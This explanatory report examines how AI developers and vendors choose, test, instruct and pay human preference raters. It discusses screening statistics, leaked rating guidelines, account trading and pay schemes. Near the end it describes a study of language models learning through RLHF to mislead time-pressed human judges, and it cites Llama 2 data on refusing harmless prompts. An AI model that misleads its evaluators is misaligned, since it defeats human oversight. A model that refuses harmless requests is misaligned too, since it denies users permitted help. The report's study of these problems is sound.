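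Using more raters reduces the influence of any one person. Movva and colleagues found that the median rater's labels had a correlation of 0.51 with the average of all raters, while the average of three random raters reached 0.72. When they split the raters randomly into two halves, the halves' averages had a correlation of 0.95. But adding raters from the same background won't correct a view that most of them share.

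Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) extended the comparison to other countries in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*. They recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries, who chatted with 21 models about subjects they chose and scored the answers. The researchers gave them no guidelines on what made an answer good. Compared with the overall ranking, one model fell seven places among participants in Asia, another rose seven among those in Africa, and a third fell four among those in the United States.

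Small samples may explain some of this movement, because random groups of 100 participants also produced noticeably different rankings. People from different places also asked about different things, and although the researchers balanced the types of conversation, they could not match every question. People still disagreed about answers when they had asked nearly the same thing, such as whether God exists. PRISM does not cleanly separate national from individual differences, and its participants all spoke English and were disproportionately White, Western and educated.

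Kirk and colleagues then simulated letting a small group choose a model for everyone. They drew groups of up to 100 British or American participants, found each group's favourite model and checked how other people had rated it. Larger representative groups generally chose better than smaller ones, and groups made up only of men tended to choose models that suited other people less well. In the American sample, the models chosen by groups of 100 White participants suited the population as a whole slightly better than those chosen by representative groups, but suited non-White participants worse.

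### When a different label is an error

One way to tell an error from a disagreement is to ask what would change the rater's mind. A rater who prefers a medical answer because she hasn't noticed a dangerous dose would presumably change her choice if a pharmacist pointed it out. But a rater who understands two poems and prefers the second hasn't made an error.

Many of the disagreements that Zhang and colleagues examined are of the second sort, or come from a prompt with more than one reasonable meaning. In one prompt, the user asks the chatbot to pretend to be a PostgreSQL database server. One answer describes the server in the first person, and the other imitates its command line. In another prompt, the user asks for acceptable ways to physically discipline a pet. One answer rejects the idea, and the other offers suggestions. The developer could settle the pet case with a rule, but no rule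 could settle which of two nonsense-verse recipes for refried beans is more enjoyable.

Raters strongly preferred opposite answers in 11% of MultiPref's pairs and 15% of HelpSteer2's. Zhang's team built reward models that predict a range of scores instead of a single number, and these were better at identifying which pairs people would disagree about.

The same label can be an error for one purpose and useful evidence for another. In DICES-350, the majority of raters disagreed with Google's safety experts on 34% of the conversations. On 30% of all conversations, the experts said unsafe and the majority said safe. The experts also write the rating guidelines, and "unsafe" included political statements and brand endorsements as well as dangerous content.

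The raters missed many violations if Google wanted them to apply its policy, but if it wanted to know what people consider unsafe, the result suggests its policy is stricter than many of them would choose. Aroyo and colleagues acknowledge that they need better ways to separate sincere differences from the effects of careless rating and badly designed tasks.

### Should raters follow policy or represent users?

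Some developers want raters to apply company policy whether or not they agree with it. The developer is responsible for what its chatbot does. Outsiders can criticise a published policy, but they can't inspect the personal standards of thousands of contractors, and nobody chose those contractors to set standards for everyone else. People may also prefer things that are bad for them. Kirk's team, which favours wider participation, notes that some people want chatbots to seem human despite evidence that this can cause harm.

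One reason to use representative raters is that the small group of people who write the policy may not know what they have missed. If none of them recognised the reference to lynching, raters who copied their judgement perfectly would miss it too. Kirk's team also argues that treating raters as interchangeable hides whose values the labels contain. But even with a representative sample, the developer still has to decide what to do when raters disagree. In PRISM's American sample, the most popular model had only a 45% chance of being someone's first choice when it appeared with three others.

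A developer that wants raters to follow its policy can recruit a small, stable team and keep the people who apply the rules accurately. The raters' backgrounds then matter mainly when they affect what the raters understand, such as whether someone recognises a regional insult.

A developer that wants its raters to represent its users needs quotas for different groups, many raters per item and a record of who gave each label. It also has to be careful with screening tests, because rejecting applicants who disagree with the developer's safety judgements could remove the people whose views the sample was meant to include. The developer can still test whether applicants read carefully.

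An AI may be a poor substitute for the missing groups. When Movva and colleagues asked GPT-4 to predict which of two racial groups would find a conversation less safe, its predictions had almost no relation to the real ratings. Newer models may do better, but a developer would need ratings from real people to find out.

Users can also supply labels. ChatGPT sometimes shows a user two answers and asks which is better, and the user knows better than any contractor what the question meant. But users have no particular reason to choose carefully, as Cai and Li (2025) point out in *Users as Annotators*. They propose showing users answers from a stronger and a weaker model, and discarding the labels of those who pick the stronger one only about half the time. A user who prefers the weaker model's style could look careless under this method. Users also can't reliably catch errors when they ask about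 subjects they don't know.

### Combining different raters

Specialists are most useful when an answer can be wrong in a way that non-specialists won't notice. A broad sample of raters is better for finding out whether people understand an answer, find it offensive or like its tone. Many prompts need both. A pharmacist could check the facts in two answers about a medicine, and people without medical training could then say which they find easier to follow.

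Sorting prompts in advance would help the developer decide where to spend its money. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) separates objective preferences from subjective ones, and over 90% of its objective pairs involved seeking information, mathematics, coding or specialist knowledge. Some pairs were so ambiguous that even trained annotators could not confidently choose a winner. Hiring a specialist to label those pairs would waste money unless the developer first clarified the question.

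Pooling all raters and taking a majority vote would lose much of the benefit of including experts. If two pharmacists notice a dangerous dose and eight other raters prefer the answer that contains it, that answer wins by eight votes to two. The developer needs to decide beforehand that a serious factual error outweighs a preference for style. It should also record judgements of accuracy and style separately, so that it can see why an answer won.

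## Testing, verifying and instructing raters

Once a developer knows what kind of rater it wants, it or its vendor usually tests applicants, checks who they are and then teaches them the task, though some projects skip a step.

### Testing agreement with the developer

OpenAI chose InstructGPT's raters on four criteria. Applicants flagged prompts and answers that could provoke strong negative feelings, for example because they were toxic, sexual or political. They also ranked several answers to the same prompt. Ouyang and colleagues compared both the flags and the rankings with their own. Applicants then answered a few sensitive prompts that needed a careful reply, and the researchers marked these answers out of seven. Finally, applicants named the topics or cultural groups for which they felt comfortable identifying sensitive speech.

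OpenAI asked that last question because it wanted a team that could recognise offence against many groups, but legally could not hire contractors by demographic background. Self-assessment is a weak substitute, since some people will overestimate their ability to notice offence.

The researchers aimed for 75% agreement on sensitive content, 75% on comparisons and an average score of six out of seven on the written answers. These were soft cutoffs, and the final choice was subjective. The 75% cutoff for comparisons is fairly demanding, because researchers in an earlier OpenAI project on summaries agreed with one another about 73% of the time. An applicant who reached 75% on similar pairs would agree with the researchers about as often as they agreed with one another.

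Meta set more tests for the people who helped train its Llama 2 model. *Llama 2* (2023) describes four. The first was a 50-minute exam in grammar, reading comprehension and writing style, and applicants needed 90% on its first part to continue. The second had 42 questions on sensitive topics, ranking and writing. Applicants had to agree with Meta's criteria on 80% of the answers and score four out of five for their writing. In the third, they graded and ranked answers in 31 questions that Meta's team had already completed, and had to match the team on more than 26. In the last, those who remained wrote answers to at least six of 18 prompts and needed an average mark above four.

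Chalkidis connects these tests with hiring people to write model answers, and says it is unclear whether preference raters took them. Meta describes them as a way of choosing people for its "different data collection tasks", and two of the four tests include ranking, so preference raters may well have taken them. If they did, the writing requirements could have excluded some good judges, such as a chemist working in a second language who might fail the grammar exam but still notice a dangerous error in an answer.

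Anthropic did much less screening in 2022. According to Chalkidis, it mainly hired American workers through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, and chose the most prolific. It didn't filter them by agreement or any other direct measure of label quality. This fits Anthropic's decision to let workers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves, which left no fixed set of right answers to test them against. But choosing prolific workers may favour speed over careful reading.

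### How much a short test can show

An applicant can pass or fail a short test by luck. Call the share of a very large number of similar items on which an applicant would match the developer their true agreement, p. If a test has 20 items and a pass mark of 15, the chance of passing is:

P(pass) = Σ C(20, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(20 − k), added up for k = 15 to 20

Here k is the number of matches, and C(20, k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the 20 items they are. When each item has two possible answers, someone who guesses has a true agreement of 50%. Of the 1,048,576 equally likely patterns of matches and misses, 21,700 contain at least 15 matches, so the guesser passes about 2% of the time.

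The table compares this test with one that has 100 items and the same 75% pass mark.

| Applicant's true agreement | Chance of passing with 20 items | Chance of passing with 100 items |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2% | Almost 0% |
| 60% | 13% | Under 1% |
| 70% | 42% | 16% |
| 80% | 80% | 91% |
| 90% | 99% | Almost 100% |

The short test is good at keeping out people who guess, but poor at separating a fairly good rater from a better one. If half of 100 applicants had a true agreement of 70% and the other half 80%, about 21 of the weaker applicants and 40 of the stronger ones would pass the 20-item test, so a third of those hired would come from the weaker half. With 100 items, about 8 weaker and 46 stronger applicants would pass, and the weaker half's share would fall to 15%.

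If an applicant's true agreement is 75%, their score has a standard deviation of about 10 percentage points on a 20-item test and about four on a 100-item test. Halving the standard deviation takes four times as many items, so the test takes longer to write and to complete.

A higher pass mark keeps out more weak applicants, but also more good ones. Meta's 31-question test required at least 27 matches, or 87%. An applicant whose true agreement rate is 80% would pass 23% of the time, and one whose rate is 90% would pass 81% of the time. Meta could accept losing some good applicants if it had plenty of them.

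With a pass mark that high, Meta presumably chose questions on which its team largely agreed. OpenAI's researchers agreed with one another about summaries 73% of the time, and someone who matched Meta's team at that rate would pass the test only about 5% of the time. A test of clear cases shows whether applicants understand the rules, but it is a weaker guide to how they will handle the difficult pairs they meet later.

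These calculations assume that items are equally hard and that each person takes the test once. If an applicant with a true agreement of 70% takes two different 20-item tests, the chance of passing at least one is 66%. Vendors therefore have a reason to stop people from reapplying under another name.

### Qualification with feedback

The Polish PLLuM project, in which six research institutions built a family of language models with government funding, used a longer process. About 40% of its raters came from the project itself, and 70 people applied from outside. The outside applicants scored model answers, corrected mistakes, wrote better answers where necessary and gave short reasons for low scores (Kocoń, Piasecki and colleagues, 2025, *PLLuM*). The project chose people whose scores were consistent with expert answers, who explained themselves clearly and who knew the subject matter.

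All the raters then worked through a pilot round of 100 gold items labelled by experts. They received individual reports on their mistakes and discussed difficult cases in groups. Only those whose agreement with the experts reached the project's threshold could go on to the main work.

The written reasons help because two applicants with the same score may need different treatment. One may have misread a criterion, which a short explanation could fix, while another may be guessing on difficult items. Rejecting both after the first attempt would lose a potentially good rater. To check whether the feedback worked, a project needs new items, because people may remember the answers to the old ones.

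### Why untested raters agreed more

OpenAI hired a second group of raters from the same vendors without giving them a screening test. These raters produced no training data, because the researchers wanted to know whether people outside the original team would also prefer InstructGPT. They agreed with one another 77.3% of the time, compared with 72.6% for the raters who had passed the test. The reported margins of error are 1.3 and 1.5 percentage points, respectively, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

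The rates of 77.3% and 72.6% measure how often raters agreed with each other. The test selected applicants for agreeing with the researchers, so these rates don't necessarily count against it.

Raters can agree often and still produce poor labels. If two raters each make the intended judgement on 80% of pairs and their mistakes are independent, both are right on 64% of pairs and both are wrong on 4%, so they agree on 68%. Two raters who always pick the longer answer agree on every pair, even if the longer answer is the intended choice only 60% of the time.

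Three of OpenAI's four criteria concerned sensitive content, but the raters marked only about 7% of the reward model's training prompts as containing any. If the items used to measure agreement were similar, being better at judging sensitive content could have had little effect on the overall agreement rate. The screened team may also have disagreed more because OpenAI wanted people who could recognise what offends different groups, and such people will sometimes notice different things.

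The result doesn't show that the test worked, either. If raters in both groups made mistakes independently on two-way choices with one intended answer, the agreement rates would imply that the untested raters were right about 87% of the time and the tested ones about 84%, but we don't know whether that assumption holds. Many of the untested raters might also have passed the test.

Tested and untested raters preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3, the older model it was built from, at about the same rate. Untested raters may therefore be good enough for comparing two models that differ that much, but a reward model has to learn from much closer comparisons. To measure the value of a screening test, a developer would need to hire some applicants who failed it, give them the same pairs as those who passed, and compare both groups' choices with carefully checked expert labels.

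### Automated interviews

Vendors now often start with an automated interview. Bianet describes video interviews in which AI avatars assess the technical depth of an applicant's answers. The software also counts words per minute and filler words such as "um" and "like", and it uses cadence, enunciation and pacing to estimate how logically the applicant thinks.

Speaking smoothly is poor evidence that an applicant can compare two written answers. Someone who is nervous or speaking a second language may pause often and still be an excellent rater. Applicants also ask one another on Reddit how to pass Mercor's interview, so a good performance may partly reflect coaching.

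An interview without rating exercises can show whether someone knows a subject, but not how often they would choose the answer the developer wants. Katie Williams, who trained as a video editor, applied for what Mercor had advertised as a video editing job. Mint reports that an AI interviewed her and that she wasn't quite sure what the work would involve. She has since written captions for video clips and rated AI-generated videos. Her training is useful for that work, but she would still need to learn how the developer wants her to rate, say, a realistic video that misses an instruction.

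Mercor also asks a small percentage of applicants to share their screens during the interview to show their work. This may make it harder for them to get help from another person or a chatbot, but only during the interview.

### When someone else uses the account

A test result is useful only if the person who passed also does the rating. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers*, an investigation by Michael Bird and Nathan Schepers, found people on Facebook and WhatsApp offering to buy, sell and rent accounts on Outlier and similar platforms. Many of the advertised accounts had supposedly already passed identity checks.

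New workers give the platform their name, address and phone number, confirm the number through a link, and provide identity documents, tax information and payment details. Someone in another country can get past these checks if a local resident lends them an identity document and a phone that can receive the confirmation message. The worker abroad then connects through a residential proxy, a service that makes internet traffic appear to come from a home in the right country. Residential proxies are harder to spot than ordinary VPNs, which also hide a user's location but use well-known addresses that platforms can recognise and block.

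Outlier bases pay on what is customary in each worker's country, so an American or European account can be worth much more than a Kenyan or Indian one. Owners can also rent out their accounts and split the earnings with whoever does the work. Many of the people offering to work on these accounts were in Kenya, possibly because Remotasks had relied on workers there until it closed its Kenyan business in March 2024.

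The reporters posed as a Spanish resident to see how the trade worked. A man with a Kenyan phone number started opening an Outlier account for them, but they stopped when the platform asked for a photo ID. He claimed to get ten false accounts a day ready for work. Another seller took $100, demanded $50 more and never delivered an account.

The reporters then advertised for someone to work on an account for 40% of its earnings, and spoke to six interested people in Kenya. One said the owner of a Canadian account paid him 50%. Another, who specialised in mathematics, sent images of an Italian account he said he had been using, with dates, project names and the address of the proxy.

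Sellers have reason to exaggerate, and the reporters never obtained a working account. The investigation is strong evidence that people are trying to trade accounts, and the images suggest that some succeed, but it gives no reliable estimate of how many labels come from these accounts.

Outlier told AlgorithmWatch that it verifies every contributor's identity, watches for suspicious behaviour and deactivates accounts when necessary. The checks seem to catch some people. A man who said he managed a team in Kenya complained that Outlier had blocked 40 of his accounts, and he didn't know how it had identified them. An American student in Germany who works for Outlier said the company had begun banning many more people.

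When someone rents a rater's account, the developer is relying on the owner's test score, and the renter may never have gone through the training. The renter may still be a good rater, and could be better than the owner. But if the developer wanted to know what Italians prefer, a rater in Nairobi using an Italian account would give it misleading data.

Traded accounts can also make a second rating useless as a check. If one person controls two accounts and rates the same pair of responses from both, the developer will see two matching labels and may mistake them for independent agreement.

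A vendor could ask raters to show their faces at random times while they work, but it would then have to protect more personal data. Bianet reports that Mercor faced several class-action lawsuits in April 2026, after a security breach at a third party exposed recorded interviews, facial biometrics and screenshots of workers' computers.

### Which qualities come first

Once admitted, raters still have to learn how to choose between a more helpful answer and a safer or more accurate one. OpenAI told InstructGPT's raters to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness when they labelled training data, but to put truthfulness and harmlessness first for most tasks when they evaluated the finished models.

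Suppose a user asks how to remove a wasps' nest. One answer gives detailed steps that carry a serious fire risk, and the other offers a little safe advice and recommends a pest controller. A rater following the training instructions could reasonably choose the detailed answer, and the same rater should choose the safer one during evaluation, so the two labels can differ without either being a mistake.

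Ouyang and colleagues said they cared most about truthfulness and harmlessness. Prioritizing these in training would have required them to decide when the model should refuse a request, and acceptable risks differ between applications. They also worried that a model trained to refuse might turn down innocent requests.

Meta's results with Llama 2 suggest this was a reasonable concern. As Meta increased the share of safety data in training, the model's wrongful refusals rose from 15% to 27% on a set of harmless prompts containing words such as "bomb" and "crack". It refused to give a recipe for "Christmas crack", mistaking the sweet for an illegal drug. On ordinary prompts, wrongful refusals never exceeded 0.05%. Meta varied the amount of safety data rather than the raters' instructions, so the experiment doesn't show what changing the instructions would have done at OpenAI.

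As an exception, the evaluation instructions let raters favour a much more helpful answer if it was only slightly less truthful or harmless and the task was not in a high-stakes area such as medical or legal advice. In borderline cases, raters were to ask which answer they would rather receive from a customer assistant. Two careful raters could still disagree about what "slightly" meant or want different things from an assistant.

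OpenAI also stopped asking raters whether an answer was "potentially harmful", because this required too much guessing about how people would use the answer. It asked narrower questions instead, such as whether the answer contained violent content or denigrated a protected group.

Meta handled the conflict between helpfulness and safety by collecting preferences about each separately. Raters could apply one standard at a time, but Meta then had to decide how to combine the results. PLLuM's raters ranked answers mainly by correctness and helpfulness, and used safety, fairness and other qualities to decide close cases. Putting safety second was less risky with outside raters because they saw only neutral prompts. PLLuM sent controversial or toxic prompts to staff with extra training.

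### Hard cases in leaked guidelines

Vendors rarely publish their instructions, but a few have leaked. Inc.'s *Surge AI Left an Internal AI Safety Doc Public* (2025) describes an 83-page safety guide for contract workers, last updated in July 2024, that Surge had left in a public Google Doc.

Many of its rules depend on small differences between requests. A chatbot should refuse to answer "how do I break into an office building?" but may explain in general terms how people break into office buildings if the user asks that instead. It may describe how guns are manufactured, but not give instructions for making a 3D-printed gun. It should refuse to write an essay about gay people pushing an agenda, but may tell an inoffensive joke about them.

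Surge's rules treat the two questions about office buildings differently, though a rater could reasonably think that they ask for the same information and deserve the same treatment. Paired examples like these are useful because they show raters which difference matters, unlike a general rule against encouraging crime. Futurism also points out that "illegal" is vague for raters working around the world, because laws differ between countries.

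Surge told workers that most of its changes allowed chatbots to do more than before. It said that anyone who marked a response as unsafe while personally thinking it was fine "may well be misreading the rules or overthinking it". This advice helps raters who are too strict, but not lenient raters who see no problem with a response that breaks the rules.

Under the guide, chatbots were also barred from giving any medical advice and were supposed to refer users to a professional. OpenAI has since paid physicians to grade detailed medical answers for HealthBench. A rater who moved to a project like that and kept following Surge's old rule would mark down the kind of answer the developer wanted.

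Surge told Inc. that the document was several years old and purely for internal research. But Surge had updated it a year before Inc.'s article, and its introduction is addressed to people marking responses as unsafe, so it was probably more than an old draft. The leak doesn't show which chatbots, if any, were trained on labels made under these rules.

Sometimes a vendor adds rules that the developer doesn't know about. beSpacific's *Here’s the list of websites gig workers used to fine-tune Anthropic’s AI* quotes a Business Insider report about a Surge spreadsheet for people working on Anthropic's models. The spreadsheet allowed sources such as Bloomberg and the New England Journal of Medicine, and banned others, including The New York Times and Reddit. Anthropic said that Surge had created the list without its involvement. If raters used the list when comparing answers, they could have marked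 an answer down for citing a newspaper that Anthropic had no objection to.

Ticong (2025) reports in *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files* that Scale AI left training materials for several customers in public Google Docs, some of which outsiders could edit. Anyone who found an editable file could have changed the instructions that raters followed.

A rater can also follow the developer's rules correctly and still produce a bad label. In *Meta's AI rules have let bots hold 'sensual' chats with kids*, Willison quotes a Reuters report on leaked Meta standards that defined what staff and contractors should treat as acceptable when building and training the company's chatbots. According to Reuters, the standards had allowed "sensual" chats with children and false medical information. A screening test based on those standards could have rejected applicants for objecting to them.

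### Teaching raters the task

Long guidelines help only if raters can find and remember the relevant rule. *PrivacyAlign* (2026) kept its training short. Raters recruited through Prolific read the guidelines and completed one practice example before starting on six items. They judged whether an AI agent had revealed private information or left out something the task required, and which of two actions was better overall.

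The researchers first tried the task themselves, then ran three pilots with five people each. They simplified the instructions, reduced the number of items per session, required longer explanations and added warnings when a rater's answers contradicted each other. These changes improve the task for everyone, whereas a stricter screening test would only have removed the people who found the original version confusing. Pilots this small can reveal unclear wording, but they will miss many of the unusual cases that come up later.

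Instructions also change after work begins. OpenAI revised the InstructGPT instructions when raters found them confusing or inconsistent, and its researchers were available to explain the changes. Victoria, a communications specialist working under a pseudonym on a project for a leading AI lab, told Bianet that her onboarding was steep and isolating, with no human guidance. The marking criteria kept changing, but team leaders rarely answered questions about them in the project's Slack channel, and some had written "No DMs!" on their profiles.

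Victoria's account comes from one project, so it can't show how common the problem is. How carefully raters read new rules also depends on whether vendors pay them for learning the rules. But even a rater who passed a rigorous test may never have seen the current rules, so a developer that substantially changes its instructions should give raters new practice items and check their answers before using their labels.

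## Pay, time limits and output targets

A rater who knows the rules also needs enough time to apply them. Suppose comparing two long answers properly takes 15 minutes, but a rater who only skims them can finish in five. The way the platform pays determines whether the rater who skims earns more than the careful one.

### What each pay scheme rewards

A rater paid a flat $20 an hour earns the same whether they work quickly or carefully, as long as there are enough tasks. Some people will let the clock run while they do something else. The vendor pays for slow work, so it has a reason to add a timer, monitoring software or a throughput target (a required number of tasks per hour). The developer may also put pressure on the vendor, as when an early OpenAI project needed 5,000 labels an hour.

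Pay per task moves the cost of slow work to the rater. If a platform pays $5 per comparison, a careful rater who takes 15 minutes earns $20 an hour, while one who skims and finishes in five minutes earns $60. Mindrift, which pays for each approved task, tells contributors that its advertised hourly figures are based on the effort it expects a task to take. In its example, one person finishes ten tasks in an hour and another finishes three, so the first earns more than three times as much. The approval check should discourage obviously careless work, but it won't discourage mistakes that it is unlikely to find.

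Alignerr, another platform, lets each project pay by the hour, by the task or by the number of turns in a conversation. Pay per turn gives raters a reason to prolong conversations, because someone who could choose between two models after three exchanges would earn more by continuing to six. Alignerr always pays reviewers by the hour, so on a per-task project raters have a financial reason to hurry but reviewers don't.

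Other platforms pay by the hour up to a cap on each task. If the rate is $20 an hour and the cap is ten minutes, a rater who skims a task in five minutes earns the full $20 an hour. A careful rater who takes 15 minutes is paid for only ten, which comes to $13.33 an hour.

Handshake tells its contributors that its time caps reflect the average time needed for similar tasks and help ensure fairness. But some tasks take longer than average, and these tend to be the difficult ones. Suppose four comparisons take a careful rater 6, 8, 10 and 24 minutes, an average of 12. If the platform caps paid time at 12 minutes per comparison, the rater works for 48 minutes and receives pay for 36, so a rate of $20 an hour becomes $15. The whole loss comes from the 24-minute comparison, where hurrying is also most likely to produce a wrong label.

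Bonuses can reward speed or accuracy, depending on what the vendor counts. Outlier says some of its projects offer extra rewards for "specific outcomes". To pay for accuracy, a vendor needs something to measure it against, such as gold items or a reviewer's opinion. A rater who earns more by matching the reviewer may start choosing whatever the reviewer seems to like.

### Advertised rates and received pay

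On 4 December 2026, *The AI Training Rate Card*, from the commercial job board AITraining.jobs, counted 3,988 open roles with a stated hourly rate. Among roles open to US residents, the median was $90 an hour for mathematics and science, and the same for red-teaming, in which people try to provoke a model into unsafe behaviour. The table shows the range of platform medians in four specialist fields.

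| Field | Lowest-paying platform | Highest-paying platform |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine and nursing | $37 | $180 |
| Law | $20 | $141 |
| Finance and accounting | $18 | $180 |
| Software and IT | $30 | $110 |

Platforms hire in different countries, which can explain some of the range in pay, but the gaps are large even among roles open to US residents. In the typical kind of work, the best-paying platform advertised 4.35 times as much as the worst-paying one.

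The highest advertised rates include $400 an hour for civil rights attorneys, reported in PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026). Advertisements don't show how many people were hired or how many hours of work they got, and these rates also cover work other than comparing answers.

Generalists earn much less. *The Human Workforce Behind AI Wants a Union* (Fraizer, 2025) reports that in May 2025, GlobalLogic's generalist raters started at $16 an hour and its super raters at $20 or more for the same kind of work. Workers placed at GlobalLogic by staffing agencies earned about two thirds of their colleagues' wages. Outlier says it pays $10 to $50 an hour, depending on skill, location and task type.

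Company averages can be misleading too. Fortune (2026) reported in January that Mercor claimed to pay an average of $86 an hour and about $2 million a day in total. Those figures imply roughly 23,000 paid hours a day, or about 47 minutes for each of Mercor's 30,000 contractors if the hours were shared equally. Some people work full time and others hardly at all, so the hourly average is a poor guide to a typical contractor's earnings. Mercor's *AI Trainer Salary*, a guide for job seekers, puts the average across AI training jobs at $31 an hour.

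Unpaid waiting, training and tests lower raters' hourly pay below the advertised rate. The best source is *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, which reports a survey of 160 US data workers carried out by the Alphabet Workers Union (AWU-CWA) and the campaign group TechEquity between April and July 2025. The median wage was $15 an hour, and the median number of paid hours was 29 a week. Two thirds of respondents spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and 26% spent more than eight. Only 30% were paid for this time. Someone with the median wage and hours who also waited eight unpaid hours a week would earn about $11.76 an hour, counting all 37 hours.

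The organisers shared the survey on social media and through worker networks, so people with complaints were probably more likely to answer. Respondents also included search raters, content moderators and writers. The results are good evidence that these conditions exist, but the percentages may not apply to preference raters in general.

Unpaid training has a more direct effect on labels. In the survey, 26% of workers received no pay for training, and 53% received none for qualification tests. One worker in Ohio said employers "suggest" training rather than require it, to avoid paying for it. A rater in that position earns less per hour by reading the guidelines carefully. AlgorithmWatch reports that John, the Outlier worker in Brighton, did 36 hours of paid work and 12 hours of unpaid training in his first three months. His starting rate of $15 an hour was therefore at most $11.25 when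 the training is counted, and tasks that ran over the expected time paid less.

### Pay cuts and lawsuits

A vendor can also cut the rate after raters have learned the job. In November 2025, Mercor ended a Meta project called Musen, which had employed about 5,000 people at its peak and paid a base rate of $21 an hour. It then offered workers a very similar project at $16, according to Futurism's *Short Changed*. Mercor said in an email that the new project would have steadier work and allow more hours a week. Someone who had worked 30 hours a week on Musen would need more than 39 hours to earn as much.

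The pay cut probably affected the labels too. People with better options are the most likely to turn down the lower rate, and some of them will be good raters. Those who accept it know the instructions, but they have also learned that a project can end months early even when the client is reportedly happy.

Steve McKinney, a former Outlier worker, sued Scale AI in December 2024. According to Virginia Lawyers Weekly's *AI company sued for wage theft, misclassification* (2025), his complaint alleged that the company attracted workers by promising $25 to $40 an hour, then reduced or refused payment when a project ran past its time limit. Bloomberg Law's *AI Trainers Get Little Time to Create Safety Data, Suit Says* (2024) reports that he also complained of having too little time to draft possible answers to questions about self-harm and violence. This work was writing rather than rating, but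 time pressure could also lead raters to misjudge such answers.

Scale disputed the claims and agreed to pay $12.5 million to settle them. King & Siegel, a law firm that represents employees, reports in *Scale AI Pays $12.5 Million Over Claims It Built Its AI Pipeline* that the settlement covers people who worked for Scale while living in California between December 2020 and February 2026. Because the case settled, no court decided whether Scale had docked pay as McKinney described.

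### How long raters get

One GlobalLogic rater told the Guardian in September 2025 that the limit for each task had fallen from 30 minutes to 15. In the union survey, a woman who worked on Google projects for Digitive, a GlobalLogic subcontractor, said she checked facts all day with five minutes per task. Another Digitive worker said the person in charge of rating projects had warned the team in a meeting to get their times down or lose their jobs.

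Two answers of 500 words each take about four minutes to read at an ordinary pace, so a rater with five minutes has one minute left to look up facts, choose an answer and explain the choice. Under that pressure, a rater can easily end up choosing the answer that looks more thorough or sounds more certain.

Developers sometimes ask for quick judgements. In 2023, Google told contractors to rate answers from Bard, its chatbot at the time, using what they already knew or a quick web search. Popular Science's *Google’s AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and ‘scared’* quotes the guidelines: "You do not need to perform a rigorous fact check." A label made quickly under that instruction can be the kind of judgement Google wanted. But in one example from the training documents, contractors had to judge Bard's advice on doses of lisinopril, a blood pressure drug. Quick ratings of that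 advice could show contractors' first impressions, but not whether the doses were safe.

In the union survey, 69% of respondents had to meet an average estimated time for each task. More than half of them, or at least 35% of everyone surveyed (about 55 people), said the estimates were often too short to do the task accurately. They were judging their own work, and nobody checked whether their labels were less accurate.

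More than 60% said they sometimes skipped tasks or passed them on because they didn't have enough time, and 33% did so frequently every week. Skipping a task or passing it on may be the right decision for a rater who would otherwise guess, but it also changes the data, because long and difficult tasks become more likely to end up with raters who are least troubled by the limit because they are very quick or not very careful.

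Google has also made it harder for raters to skip tasks they lack the knowledge to judge. According to AWU-CWA and TechEquity, it used to encourage raters to hand specialised answers to someone with more expertise, but in late 2024 it began telling them to rate the parts they understood. A rater who understands the introduction to an answer about gene therapy, for example, might give the answer a good score without being able to judge the treatment it recommends.

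The survey's summary says that 87% of respondents are "regularly" assigned tasks for which they are not adequately trained. This seems to include everyone who didn't answer "never". 20% said it happened several times a day, 26% several times a week, and 37% at least once a month. The 46% who got such tasks at least several times a week are a better measure of how many workers regularly face the problem.

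Raters on several platforms describe losing pay when they exceed the time limit. A worker for Telus, another of Google's suppliers, might have five minutes to review a YouTube video that could be three hours long, and would be paid for only five minutes even if the review took ten. A former Outlier worker said that tasks on some projects expired at the time limit and paid nothing. Under that rule, a rater earning $20 an hour on a task with a one-hour limit would receive $19.67 for 59 minutes of work and nothing for 61. A rater who still has half an answer to read after 55 minutes therefore has a strong reason to submit a rating before finishing it.

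The same worker had two hours to make a model produce a bad answer, and earned nothing if it didn't. When pay depends partly on how the model behaves, a rater running out of time may be tempted to report a harmless answer as a bad one.

These accounts come from a few people, some of whom had left on bad terms, but they come from different companies. Victoria, the communications specialist who worked for a leading AI lab through another vendor, told Bianet that the client sharply reduced the time allowed for each task and that overruns went unpaid. So unpaid overruns are probably not confined to one badly run project, but nobody has measured how common they are.

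GlobalLogic's workers had to be accurate as well as fast. Fraizer reports that the company expected its content moderators to maintain 97% accuracy and forbade them from asking one another too many questions. A rater who can't take more time or ask a colleague has to guess which answer the checker will accept.

### Whether higher pay improves accuracy

The best-known early experiment suggests that raising the rate alone may not improve accuracy. In *Financial Incentives and the "Performance of Crowds"*, Mason and Watts (2009) had Mechanical Turk workers put traffic-camera images in chronological order. Workers paid more per task completed more tasks, but no more accurately. They also thought their work was worth more, so they didn't feel better paid. In a second experiment, paying people for completing a set amount of work produced better results at lower cost than an equivalent payment for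 each piece.

Ho and colleagues tested bonuses for good work in *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork* (2015). The bonuses improved proofreading if they were large enough for workers to notice. The exact standard for earning one mattered less. On other tasks the bonuses made no difference, because trying harder didn't improve the result. The researchers also found that workers already expected to lose their payment if they did very badly, so even a flat fee gave them some reason to be accurate.

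A bonus might well improve preference labels that depend on careful checking, such as whether a quotation is real or a program runs, if raters have enough time to check. But it can't give raters knowledge they lack or settle differences of taste.

Neither experiment involved comparing chatbot answers. The payments were also small, and people who do a few tasks for extra money may respond differently from people who live on their income from rating. The researchers varied the pay among people who had already signed up, so the experiments can't show whether a higher advertised rate would have attracted better workers, which may be the main benefit of paying more.

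### Judging difficult answers against the clock

A later experiment combined bonuses for accuracy with strict time limits. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) recruited 35 people through Upwork to judge answers to questions about long passages. Most said they were teachers, writers, editors or students. They had three minutes to decide which of two answers was correct, with the help of a model's argument for one of them. They earned $3 for a correct decision and $1.50 for a wrong one. Ten computer science or electronic engineering students had ten minutes to judge whether a program worked. When fully confident, they earned $9 if they were right but only $1 if they were wrong.

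Each group judged answers from a model before and after reinforcement learning, without knowing which was which. For the reading questions, the researchers trained one model with a reward model based on people's judgements of similar arguments, and another with a reward model based on general chatbot preferences. For programming, they rewarded the model for passing two simple tests, because their evaluators tended to write simple tests too.

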